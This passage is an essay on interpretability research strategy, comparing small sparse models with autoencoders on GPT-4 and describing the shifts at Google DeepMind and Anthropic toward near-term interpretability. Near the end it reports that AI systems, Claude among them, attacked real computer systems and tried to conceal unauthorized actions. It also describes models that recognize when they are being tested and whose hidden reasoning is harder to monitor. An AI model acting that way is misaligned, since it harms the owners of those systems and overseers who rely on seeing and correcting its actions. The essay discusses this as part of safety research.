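To check how much the autoencoder missed, the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. The loss rose to what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the increase in loss from the reconstruction with the increase from setting all the activations to zero. Zeroing the activations raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

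The 2024 project therefore described one layer of a widely used model incompletely, while the sparse study described a few simple behaviors almost completely in models that nobody uses. Gao worked on both for the same employer, so the choice of scale is better explained by the method than by a general preference for small models or a lack of access to large ones. Weight-sparse training has to start from scratch, whereas an autoencoder can start from a finished model.

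The autoencoder researchers also used small models, tuning the size of the training steps on small autoencoders and extending the trend to large ones, much as Kaplan and colleagues had done with loss. They found that, for the same number of active entries, a larger language model needs a larger autoencoder to reach the same accuracy. This is a reason for caution about small test cases, since an autoencoder big enough for GPT-2 Small would not be big enough for GPT-4.

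### What OpenAI's wealth does and doesn't show

OpenAI's ability to afford enormous models does not show that its researchers had scientific reasons for using tiny ones. That inference depends on three assumptions: that OpenAI made the choice, that money was not a constraint, and that the researchers would not have preferred a larger model. At least one of these is doubtful for each of the three studies.

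The double descent study was mainly Harvard's work, so OpenAI did not really choose its scale. The size of the experiments reflects what a well-connected university group could do in 2019 more than it reflects OpenAI's priorities.

The sparse study does not fit the other two assumptions. Its researchers want larger models but say that compute limits them. Even a rich company can find a method too expensive if it multiplies the cost of everything by a hundred or more.

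The argument works best for grokking. Even with a hundred times as many parameters, the million-step run would take only about ten minutes on an H100 at top speed, so limited compute can't have ruled out a larger network. The team found grokking by accident, so it didn't choose the original size with grokking in mind. But the small amount of compute required suggests that the team saw little to gain from a larger network once it had found the effect.

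A company's total compute is also a poor guide to what any one team can use. Research projects compete for it with products and the next large training run, and none of the three teams published its compute budget. Researchers' time can also be scarcer than processors. Gao and colleagues needed about a researcher-day to trace even a simple circuit, and more processors would have produced more circuits without adding people to read them.

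These three papers were also selected because they are well known and used small networks, so they can't show how often OpenAI chooses small networks. OpenAI's larger-scale work in the same period included the scaling laws, GPT-3 and the GPT-4 autoencoder. A fair test would look at the sizes of all OpenAI's research projects, including unpublished ones. Small studies may also become well known more easily because outsiders can repeat them and write papers about them, so someone judging by citations alone could easily overestimate how much of OpenAI's research is done at this scale.

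### Full understanding or results now

One of the main disagreements in interpretability research is now whether to study small, readable models or the models people use. Gao's side, often called ambitious interpretability, aims to understand a whole model down to its individual connections, starting with one small enough to make that possible, such as the readable model at GPT-3's level that Gao and colleagues hope to train.

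In its summary of the sparse study, OpenAI acknowledges that this is still far off. It calls the work "a very ambitious bet" and says mechanistic interpretability has so far been less immediately useful than reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. But OpenAI also warns that this written reasoning may not always reveal a model's thinking, and says a detailed account of the model's mechanisms would rest on fewer assumptions.

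Less than three weeks later, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved in the opposite direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues, describes a shift over the previous year from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. The team chooses problems that suit its strengths and checks its progress with experiments. Nanda himself had earlier led the work that reverse engineered the grokking network.

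In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda mentions the influence of Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Nobody could have studied this in a network that only adds numbers or completes simple Python code. Some of the behavior that worries safety researchers appears only in capable models, which limits what researchers can learn from small ones.

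Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had historically aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey gives two main reasons. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions, so investigators need to find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

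OpenAI had warned about this development a year earlier, and had used the possibility to argue for patient work on complete explanations. Anthropic uses the evidence that it is happening to argue for tools that inspect the activations of current models now. Both agree that researchers need to look inside the models, but they differ on whether a partial view is good enough and whether there is time to wait for a complete one.

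The results of earlier methods give some support to the near-term side. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how researchers found seemingly clear concepts in an artificially simple network of 512 neurons, then had much less success with real language models. Different teams got different results from the same model, and using the concepts for practical tasks such as lie detection generally worked no better than simpler methods. The sparse circuits could have the same problems, since they also come from small models and simple tasks.

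Supporters of ambitious interpretability can reply that most of those failures involved adding a dictionary to a tangled network after training, which weight-sparse training avoids. This is a fair defense of the method, but it doesn't show that circuits in sparse models resemble those in dense ones.

According to excerpts in *I Can See Everything*, Nick Cammarata recently claimed that researchers misread the classic evidence from early models that neurons mix unrelated concepts. If so, the field spent years on a problem that small and early models made look worse than it is in large ones. The review describes the work as important but well short of solving interpretability.

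At present, the near-term side has the better case for anyone who needs to know why a deployed model did something. The direct evidence linking sparse circuits to dense models is still limited to two channels in a four-layer network. But the changes at Google DeepMind and Anthropic are decisions about priorities, and neither team has shown that full understanding is impossible. A large company could also pursue both at the current scale without using much of its computing power. Researchers' time is the tighter constraint, because they could be investigating the latest models instead.
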